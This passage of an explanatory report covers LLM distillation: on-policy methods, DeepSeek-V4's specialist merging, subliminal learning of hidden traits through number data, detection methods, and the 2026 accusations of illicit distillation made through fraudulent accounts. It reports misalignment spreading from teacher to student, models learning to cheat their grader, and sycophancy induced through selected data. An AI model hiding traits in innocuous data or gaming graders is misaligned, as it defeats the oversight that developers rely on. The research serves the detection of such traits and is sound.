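| On-policy distillation | 66.6% | 39.4% | 79.1% | 56.6% |

The two older methods barely helped the smaller student and harmed the larger one. Shao and colleagues did not investigate why. DeepSeek's success with 800,000 samples shows that copying can work well with different data. Training on mathematics also did not consistently improve programming, instruction following or general knowledge.

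Part of the gain was in reliability. On AIME 2024, the smaller student's average accuracy rose from 4.2% to 9.2%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts stayed at 16.7%. This would be expected from a loss that makes a student more likely to give good answers it could already produce. The larger student also made progress on new problems. On AIME 2025, the share it solved at least once rose from 23% to 40%.

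Comparing the two models only on the token the student wrote takes little compute but gives a noisy signal. Comparing them on the whole vocabulary gives the most complete signal, but Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,646 tokens. A common compromise is to compare only the student's most likely tokens, for example the top 16, but this ignores the rest. *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation* (Meng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction whenever the student writes a token outside that group. With the correction, a 4-billion-parameter student's average on seven mathematics tests rose from 21.8% to 45.1%, compared with 40.7% for the uncorrected method. Its 8-billion-parameter teacher scored 47.7%, so distillation closed about 90% of the gap. A 1.7-billion-parameter student closed only 37%.

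### How DeepSeek merged its specialists

Developers also use on-policy distillation to combine several models of the same size. Training one model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, chat and office work at once is difficult, because progress on one task can undo progress on another. DeepSeek's earlier recipe ended with this kind of mixed training, but for V4 DeepSeek merged specialist models instead.

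For each specialist, DeepSeek starts with a copy of the same pretrained base model and fine-tunes it on high-quality examples from one domain, such as mathematics, programming, agent tasks or instruction following. It then trains the copy with reinforcement learning on prompts and rewards for that domain, using GRPO, the group-based method from the rubric examples.

DeepSeek also trains separate specialists for three levels of effort. One answers without written reasoning, one reasons at length, and one reasons for as long as it can. They differ in how much text they can handle and how strongly the reward penalises long answers. For the highest level, DeepSeek also instructs the model to break the problem down thoroughly and test its logic.

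The specialists then become the teachers of one final model, and training minimises a weighted sum of reverse divergences:

loss = w₁D(q ‖ p₁) + w₂D(q ‖ p₂) + … + w_N D(q ‖ p_N)

Here q is the student, pᵢ is specialist i, and wᵢ is a weight that depends on that specialist's importance. The student is meant to follow the mathematics specialist on mathematics problems and the programming specialist on code. *DeepSeek-V4* describes this as a way to avoid the performance loss that often results from averaging several models' parameters or from mixed reinforcement learning.

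DeepSeek compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary because it found that using only the written token often makes training unstable. For a 10,000-token answer, that means about 1.3 billion probabilities from one teacher, far too many to store for every answer. DeepSeek therefore saves the teacher's internal state just before its final layer, which is a much smaller set of numbers, and recalculates the probabilities when it needs them. The teachers' parameters stay in shared storage until needed. The training program groups examples by teacher so that it holds only one teacher's final layer in a processor's memory at a time.

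The merged model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scores higher at each of its three levels of effort. On the February 2026 mathematics competition, it scores 31.7% without written reasoning, 94.0% with long reasoning and 95.2% at the highest level. DeepSeek compares the model with competitors rather than with its own specialists, so these results do not show how much of each specialist's skill it kept.

Shao and colleagues also list Qwen3, MiMo, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the model families that use on-policy distillation, either to merge specialist models or to pass skills to smaller models.

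### When on-policy distillation fails

A better teacher does not always produce a better student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried two teachers on the 1.5-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. One was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter version, trained on the same kind of R1 data. The other was JustRL-1.5B, a copy of the student trained further with reinforcement learning. The larger teacher was slightly better at mathematics, but the student learned nothing useful from it. With JustRL-1.5B as its teacher, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them.

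The team then reversed the roles and made JustRL-1.5B the student. When the teacher was the same model before reinforcement learning, JustRL-1.5B lost almost exactly what it had gained from that training. The 7-billion-parameter teacher had the same effect, even though it scored higher than JustRL-1.5B at the start. Li and colleagues conclude that the two teachers reason in nearly the same way, and that on-policy distillation copies this way of reasoning whether or not it improves the student.

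A student can also pick up a useful habit this way. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a model that learned from its teacher to reason more briefly, with no reward for correct answers, and performed as well as before. The same process can pass on unintended traits.

Li and colleagues identify two conditions for successful distillation. The teacher must have learned something new, for example through reinforcement learning, and the two models must already reason in similar ways. They measured similarity by comparing each model's 16 most likely tokens at every position. In successful runs, the overlap rose from about 72% to more than 91%, while in failed runs it hardly changed. DeepSeek's specialists probably meet both conditions, since they share a base model with the student and have each had further training in their own domain.

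*Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) examined the corrections that the useful and useless teachers make. The strongest corrections from teachers improved by reinforcement learning fell more often at the start of sentences and at points that determine the student's next step. Those from larger teachers fell more often on technical content, such as numbers and mathematical facts. A correction to the choice of next step may apply to many problems, whereas a correction to a number may help with only one. Corrections from different tokens can also partly cancel each other out, and the study found that this cancellation helped to distinguish stalled runs from successful ones.

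Distillation can also make a weak student worse. The student may copy the teacher's surface habits, such as writing "wait" and starting again, without being able to continue sensibly. Its answers then become less coherent, and the next round of training uses those answers. The teacher's probabilities help little at that point, because they show how the teacher would continue a confused text rather than how to avoid the confusion.

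Long answers cause a similar problem. Li and colleagues cut off the student's answers at different points and had the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. Training worked best with answers limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000, training became unstable, first at the ends of the answers and then earlier in them.

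This is a serious concern for agents, which may work through hundreds of thousands of tokens. Even so, DeepSeek built its system to run on-policy distillation on sequences of up to a million tokens. DeepSeek's student and teachers are much larger than most pairs in these experiments and more closely related to each other, so they may diverge more slowly, but nobody has tested this directly.

Fine-tuning a student on a teacher's answers can prepare it for on-policy distillation. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 200,000 answers from a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The student then gained more from on-policy distillation than one that skipped this step, and it stayed ahead throughout training. Hong and colleagues found that this preparation can help even when it does not immediately raise the student's accuracy. Using prompts from the teacher's training also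 helps, but it reduces the variety of the student's answers, so Li and colleagues suggest mixing in other prompts.

### Whether a student can surpass its teacher

All of these losses are lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, so imitation alone does not train a student to surpass its teacher. A student can still do better than a single teacher by learning from several. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech recognition networks that differed only in their random starting values. A single network classified 58.9% of short sound segments correctly. Averaging all ten networks' predictions partly cancelled out their individual errors and raised accuracy to 61.1%. A student the same size as one network, trained to match that average, reached 60.8%. A model merged from specialists can likewise be better overall than any of its teachers, even if it is slightly worse than each one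 in that teacher's own field.

A student needs information its teachers don't have to go beyond what they can do together. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes versions of on-policy distillation that add a reward for good results, which can allow the student to surpass its teacher. Another method uses two copies of the same model. One is shown the reference solution and becomes the teacher, and the other learns to reason as if it had seen the solution too. According to *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026), this can make the student worse at unfamiliar problems, because a teacher that has been shown the answer tends to express less doubt and the student learns to do the same.

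After distillation, developers can also continue training the model with reinforcement learning. JustRL-1.5B began as a model distilled from R1, and reinforcement learning made it almost as good at mathematics as a distilled model more than four times its size, though it was still far from surpassing R1. DeepSeek's researchers had expected reinforcement learning to improve distilled models, but they warned that progress beyond human intelligence might require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

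## What a student model inherits besides skill

A distillation loss rewards a student for matching everything in the teacher's output, including traits the developer never meant to copy. Suppose a teacher opens its answers with a compliment, refuses harmless questions about medicines, gives the wrong year for a treaty and favors one side on taxation. A student trained on those answers learns all four along with the useful content. Models that researchers fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers copied the layout of those answers, and OpenAI's models probably passed on the habit of mentioning goblins in the same way.

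A careful reader of the data could find traits like these, though a slight political lean is hard to spot in a few thousand answers. Wrong names are the easiest to count because the model's maker is known.

### Models that give another company's name

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists early examples of models misidentifying themselves. Google's Gemini Pro gave its name as Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese, and ByteDance's Seed identified itself as a GPT model. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI.

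Web text can also cause such mistakes, which people often take as proof of distillation. The web is full of chatbot transcripts, and a model trained on pages where a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT may learn to do the same. The new model's own name barely appears online before its release. Gemini Pro's mistake fits this explanation well, since Google is more likely to have crawled Chinese pages containing Wenxin's answers than to have distilled Baidu's model.

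*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 models with prompts that hid the question of identity in a story, a picture or an unrelated task, and used another model to generate up to three follow-up questions. MiniMax-M2.5 directly gave a false identity in 82% of conversations and Qwen3.5-Plus in 74%, while GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast almost never did. Krishna and Jain designed the prompts to produce mistakes, so these rates don't represent everyday use. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with plainer questions, and they gave the right model family in all but six of 320 trials. In one of the six, an OpenAI model identified itself as Claude Instant, but that is weak evidence that OpenAI distilled Claude.

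The rates also fell quickly between versions, from 74% to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus and from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6. The developers probably trained the new versions to give the right name, though they may instead have used less text from other models. A model giving its correct name is therefore not evidence that its developer avoided distillation.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a teacher model can pass a trait to a student model through data in which no reader could find it, which they called subliminal learning. Usually, a system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the researchers ask it to continue a list such as 378, 232, 489, 550 with more random numbers. They delete every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on about 10,000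 of the remaining answers, without the system prompt. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often says cats.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and several animals. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to such questions. Students of a teacher that preferred wolves mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers with Qwen's standard system prompt, and in up to 97.9% when training and testing both used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at all.

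Controls suggest that the numbers carry the preference. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also trained students on numbers from the unmodified model, and those students did not acquire the preference. In GPT-4.1 nano, Cloud and colleagues greatly weakened the transfer by shuffling the numbers across answers. They also had language models examine the numbers, and showed the numbers to a model as examples in a prompt. Neither method revealed the trait, according to Hadley and Gultepe (2026) in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*.

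Cloud and colleagues found that harmful behaviour can spread the same way. Students became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, extended this to other forms of distillation. They made teachers misaligned by fine-tuning them on harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The students started as copies of the original, well-behaved model and learned from these teachers on harmless prompts.

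Training the student to copy the teacher's answers transferred the least misalignment. Training it to match the teacher's probabilities transferred more, as did on-policy distillation, in which the student trains on no text written by the teacher. The teacher largely determined which kinds of task brought out the harmful behaviour, while the training data determined how much of that behaviour the student picked up.

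### The theorem about a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. If the teacher and student start from the same parameters, one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher.

Call the shared starting parameters θ₀ and the teacher's parameters θ₀ + Δ. Let J describe how much each parameter affects the outputs on the training data. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write the core of the argument in two lines, to which the third adds the conclusion:

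gap between the teacher's and student's outputs ≈ JΔ

student's first step: δ = ηJᵀJΔ

movement towards the teacher: Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

Here η is the step size. The last line is a square times a positive number, so it cannot be negative. As an invented example, suppose the teacher's training raised a parameter for liking owls by 2 and a parameter for tidy layout by 1. The table shows the student's first step, with η = 0.1, on three sets of number prompts:

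| Effect of the owl and layout parameters on the numbers | Output gap JΔ | Change in owl parameter | Change in layout parameter | Δ · δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.9 |
| −1 and 3 | 1 | −0.1 | +0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 and −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first set, the student starts to like owls although the data contains only numbers. On the second, it moves closer to the teacher overall but slightly away from liking owls. On the third, it learns nothing, because the teacher's two changes cancel out in its numbers. So the theorem does not guarantee that any particular trait will transfer. A stronger result holds if the teacher acquired the trait in a single small step that lowered some loss. Δ then points in the direction that lowers that loss fastest, and the student's first step cannot raise the loss either.

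The guarantee covers only the first training step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) followed a small image network through a whole training run. The teacher had learned to recognise handwritten digits, and the student only copied extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. The student still recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. About 78% of its steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The average alignment was 0.0075, where 1 would mean exactly the right direction.

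Zhang and Chen found that a student may not inherit its teacher's mistakes even when both start from the same network. They trained networks to classify digits and clothes, then taught a copy of each, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. The students started from the original networks and learned to match the teachers' outputs on digits alone. With a small, simple network, students made the clothing mistake about 41% as often as their teachers. Students hardly ever made it in two convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition.

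### What carries the signal

In number sequences, much of the signal seems to lie in a few positions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work by Schrodi and colleagues on "divergence tokens", the rare points where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Leaving those tokens out of the loss removed most of the transfer.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines the models' internal states. A system prompt about cats shifts the teacher's internal state in a fairly constant direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student's preference almost disappeared. This also helps explain why only some traits transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and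 frogs, adding the corresponding direction to the original model did not change its stated preference, and students of teachers prompted with those animals did not acquire the preference.

The link between cats and particular numbers appears to be mostly an accident of the model's parameters. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's parameters, then used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model, whereas noise should have weakened a link that depended on meaning, such as cats having nine lives. Contrary to Blank and colleagues, they also found that students of teachers with a system prompt acquired the preference without learning a constant internal shift.

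Nief and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, transfer was strongest for additions of moderate size and vanished when they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the parameters, but in a model with only 160 million of them. Nief and colleagues also found no transfer in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 8B students chose the target animal almost every time, which suggests that details of the training matter a great deal.

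### Transfer between different models

Early experiments suggested that subliminal learning required a shared starting point, since Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models. Tang and colleagues tested this with small open models from the Pythia and Olmo families, whose developers had varied the initial parameters, the training data and its order. They compared students of an animal-loving teacher with control students:

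| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Same Olmo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Olmo, different initial parameters and web data | 37% | 2.5 |
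| Pythia and Olmo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row contains at least three times as many successful students as chance could plausibly produce. A shared start is therefore not necessary for the effect, but it makes the effect much stronger. The largest gains between different Pythia models often came only after training so long that it damaged the student's language ability.

Some of the signal in these small models is also simpler than the original experiments suggested. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often the teacher used each number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in Olmo.

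With on-policy distillation, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in small Pythia models, starting from the same weights did not consistently increase the transfer. But much of this transfer is not really hidden, because the student can learn from the teacher's raised probability for "bear" as a possible next word even when the text contains no animals. When the researchers left animal names out of the loss, almost none of the preference passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one.

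Traits may pass between model families more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) selected existing preference pairs by how well they agreed with a hidden instruction. Training on these subsets made models sycophantic or misaligned, including models other than the one used for the selection.

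### DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-6 Astra

DeepSeek-V4's specialists meet the shared-start condition because they and the final model come from the same pretrained base. If the programming specialist picked up an odd political opinion during reinforcement learning, the final model could acquire it from programming prompts alone, even if all politics were removed from them. DeepSeek also compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary, so an opinion can show in the probabilities of words that never appear in the text.

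None of this shows that it happened. The theorem covers only small steps, but long fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have moved each specialist away from the base. The final model also learns from more than ten teachers, and those without the opinion may counteract it.

Another possible channel is the model's scoring of its own answers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) showed that a judge model's hidden preference can reach the model it scores through the rewards alone. They detected no transfer when the judge had the same preference but was built on a different model from the student. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training in which the network also grades its own answers, so the judge and the student are the same network. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found a similar but weaker effect when a small open model chose between pairs of answers.

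OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model, though its predecessors wrote some of its training data. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect hidden traits to pass from those models to GPT-6 Astra, and the experiments with different models suggest that any such transfer would be weak.

But the declaration does not rule out inheritance. A student model picks up visible habits, errors and opinions from its teacher's ordinary text, whether or not the two models share a starting point. OpenAI also used "specialized internal" models to generate data, and some of these could have been built from GPT-6 Astra, much as DeepSeek's specialists are built from its base model. Any later model that OpenAI builds on GPT-6 Astra and trains on its answers would also share a starting point with its teacher.

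### Whether safety training survives distillation

Good behaviour seems to pass to students at least as easily as bad behaviour. Askin and colleagues took models that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly harmful and trained them on good answers. They tested 12 kinds of data, one for each combination of three subjects and four tasks, and almost every kind was enough by itself to bring the rate of harmful answers close to zero. Distillation from a well-behaved teacher also restored good behaviour.

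This is encouraging, but the tests measured whether models gave harmful answers to ordinary requests, not whether they refused dangerous ones. The students were also already trained as assistants before distillation, and had 7 to 14 billion parameters. If a base model were distilled only on a teacher's solutions to maths problems, its training data would contain no refusals, and it might not learn when to refuse.

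Filtering out bad examples is not a reliable substitute for a good teacher model. Askin and colleagues cite a study of realistic training pipelines in which models learned to cheat their grader. Removing the cheating episodes from the data did not prevent misalignment in the models trained on the rest.

### Whether models are growing more alike

Distillation makes a student resemble its teacher by design, so if many developers train their models on the outputs of the same few teachers, those models should become more alike. Evidence that this is happening is limited. Krishna and Jain cite work by Lee and colleagues, who compared models' answers and their claims about identity. They concluded that many well-known models show a high degree of distillation. But models can also give similar answers because they trained on the same web pages, a growing share of which contain AI-written text. Without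 access to the training data, outsiders can't separate these causes.

### Finding and removing inherited traits

Since a text filter can't catch a preference for cats in a list of numbers, researchers have begun to use the model as a detector. Hu and colleagues look for a system prompt that would make the suspicious data most probable. They replace the prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and train only those. Then they ask the model to describe the trained vectors in words, and keep the sentences that best predict the data.

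With no prompt, the average loss on the numbers was 0.523. The teacher's real prompt lowered it to 0.410, and the recovered prompts lowered it to 0.437. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal, and one described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". The method even worked on some data from which students had failed to learn the preference. But these conditions were favourable because a short prompt had created the trait. A trait that emerged over months of training may have no such simple description.

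Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, search the student's parameters instead. They have one teacher write several datasets on different tasks and fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each. Skills change the parameters differently from task to task, while a hidden trait should change them in much the same way each time. The method therefore looks for the most consistent change:

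trait direction ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

Δ̄ is the average change in the parameters, and S measures how much the changes vary between tasks. Multiplying Δ̄ by S⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot. Researchers can exaggerate the resulting direction until the model reveals the trait, for instance by mentioning an animal in answers about something else. They can also remove the direction from the parameters, which in tests on Qwen2.5-7B suppressed the animal preferences with almost no loss of skill. But the method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait, so a person has to interpret it.

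Ordinary behavioural tests can miss an inherited trait if they use the wrong system prompt. In a study by Nief and colleagues, a student model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the system prompt identified it as ChatGPT, but in less than 1% when the prompt identified it as Qwen.

Records of where data came from can help developers decide what to test. If a record shows that the teacher and student share a base model, hidden transfer is a greater risk and developers need to check the teacher itself. But a record that names the teacher does not describe its traits, and a public summary such as OpenAI's leaves some teachers unnamed.

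## Distilling a competitor's model without permission

Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones, and some let outsiders do the same. DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allows anyone to train other models on R1's answers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms let customers use a model's answers in their own work, but forbid using them to develop a competing model. Anthropic also refuses to sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, citing national security.

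Fine-tuning a rival chatbot on a few thousand of Claude's answers would break these terms, but the 2026 dispute concerns copying on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines "illicit distillation" as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to replicate a model's abilities without authorisation, typically through fake accounts.

### The accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In September it accused seven developers, including the same three, and reported much larger numbers:

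| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Skills or data sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Reasoning; grading answers against rubrics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | Coding agents and tool use |
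| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July | Long agent tasks, software engineering |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Reasoning; cleaning and scoring of training data |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Better versions of its own users' coding sessions |
| SenseTime | – | No count | Conversations with Claude bought from data vendors |

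MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic noticed. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it. DeepSeek's requests in the February report were few but varied. Some used Claude as a reward model for reinforcement learning, and others asked for inoffensive answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's models to avoid censored subjects.

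According to Anthropic, the developers mostly bought access to Claude from resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its replies. Some requests contained passwords or confidential company documents, so people who thought they were using a Chinese model were sending this information to an American company.

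Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses, payment patterns and details that matched particular employees. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its findings, but outsiders cannot check them because it has published counts and descriptions rather than the underlying records.

OpenAI made a similar accusation in February in a letter to the House Select Committee on China, reporting signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (Defense One, 2026). In the letter, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect answers automatically and of getting around access restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation too (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese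 lab of distilling models*).

That month, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Parts of the advisory are careless. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but neither was available until later. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, though OpenAI had released it under an open licence that doesn't forbid distillation.

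### Replies from China

The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had responded when TechInformed published its report, and Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* in June. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, who called Anthropic's claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation was widely used (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

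Scholars at Fudan University interpret the American response as unease about China's progress, especially its open models. In September, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

### How much the copying explains

The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek would make a small dataset compared with the about 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. But MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are nearly six times the 2.27 million examples used to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, and Alibaba's 151 million are more than 66 times that number.

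These exchanges contain far less text than pretraining data. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's would total about 300 billion tokens, or 0.9% of the 33 trillion used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4. They could still influence a model more than their share of the tokens suggests, because developers would use them in the later stages of training, where small amounts of data can change a model a lot.

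An exchange is also not the same as a training example, because an agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one task, and some requests asked Claude to grade or clean other text. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were for cleaning data Zhipu had already distilled.

The three American agencies make the strongest claim, calling distillation the "core" of the accused companies' development strategy. Anthropic says only that Chinese developers' rapid advances depend on it "in significant part". In September it added that distillation had significantly improved coding, reasoning and agent skills in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gave no scores. Anthropic also has an interest in this explanation because it supports export controls on advanced chips, and if Chinese progress comes from copying, it is not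 evidence that the controls have failed.

A delay at Z.ai provides some evidence from the Chinese side. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But in the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let the model match others about three or four times its size. If so, the company can still improve its models through engineering, although it may also have been using answers it collected earlier.

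The distillation experiments suggest that copying has a more limited effect, because a model trained on another model's answers picks up methods and style much better than broad knowledge. DeepSeek has also published training methods of its own. Copying could therefore save a developer much of the work of post-training, particularly for agents and code, without replacing the rest.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours sanctions but concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular developer. The later disclosures do not settle this either, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that they do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. A direct test would compare two versions of a model, one trained with the copied answers and one without, and only the accused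 companies could run it.

### Contract, copyright and trade secrets

Breach of contract is the simplest legal claim, because anyone who opens an account accepts the developer's terms. A company that buys transcripts from a reseller, as SenseTime allegedly did, may never have accepted them. Even a clear breach by a company in China would be hard to pursue from the United States.

Copyright does little to help a developer whose model has been distilled. American law protects only works with a human author, as an appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, so nobody owns the copyright in an answer that a model wrote alone. OpenAI's terms also assign any rights in an answer to the customer. An answer that reproduces a passage from a book may give the book's author a claim, but not the model's developer.

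Trade secret law is less settled. A developer keeps its model's parameters and training methods secret, but sells the model's answers to the public. Just Security calls it a novel question whether systematically collected answers can count as trade secrets. Charges of unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may fit better, because the alleged campaigns used false credentials to bypass restrictions. Using stolen payment cards is illegal whatever the purpose. Prosecutors would still struggle to bring defendants from China to court.

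### NSTM-4 and later government action

The White House responded on 23 April 2026 with NSTM-4, a memorandum titled *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". He named no companies and made four commitments:

- to share information with American AI companies about attempted distillation
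- to help those companies coordinate their defences
- to develop best practices for detecting and countering distillation
- to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable

Kratsios acknowledged that the copies lack the full abilities of the originals (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026), but they can appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost (ASIS International, *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI*). The memorandum sets out policy but creates no binding rules and announces no sanctions (The Next Web, *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*).

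Congress has considered stronger measures. On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible, require it to publish a list of them, and let the president freeze their assets. Officials would also have to decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. The bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate.

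In June, President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to help protect leading models from foreign theft, including distillation (The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*). By mid-October, the government had still not put any company on the Entity List for distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Zhipu had been on the list since January 2025, but for advancing China's military modernisation.

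A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November may hurt the accused companies more. It requires Chinese companies to get licences to use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. The rule restricts computing power rather than copying, so it will be hard to tell how much of any future slowdown comes from the defences against distillation.

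### Safeguards, investment and open research

Anthropic's main safety argument is that a distilled model acquires dangerous skills without the safeguards that restrict them. In its own research, Anthropic found that a distilled model could help with biological or cyber threats even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. This is plausible, since general reasoning helps with almost any task, and answers about programming would contain few refusals to learn from. But a developer can add safeguards after distillation. If it then releases the model openly, users can usually remove those safeguards with a little more training, as they can with open models made without distillation.

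The economic argument is that if rivals can copy expensive skills cheaply and give them away, developers will find it harder to recover the cost of producing them. Lawfare reports that Anthropic wrote in a June letter to American lawmakers that Alibaba's campaign turned American investment into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors".

Critics reply that American developers also trained on other people's work without asking. Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", and Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's accusations alongside its $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Just Security answers that the Chinese campaigns used fraud to get past access controls, and that authors can sue American companies in American courts. The second point is stronger, because Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. Other critics suspect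 that Anthropic wants tighter regulation of its Chinese competitors to protect its market position (*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*).

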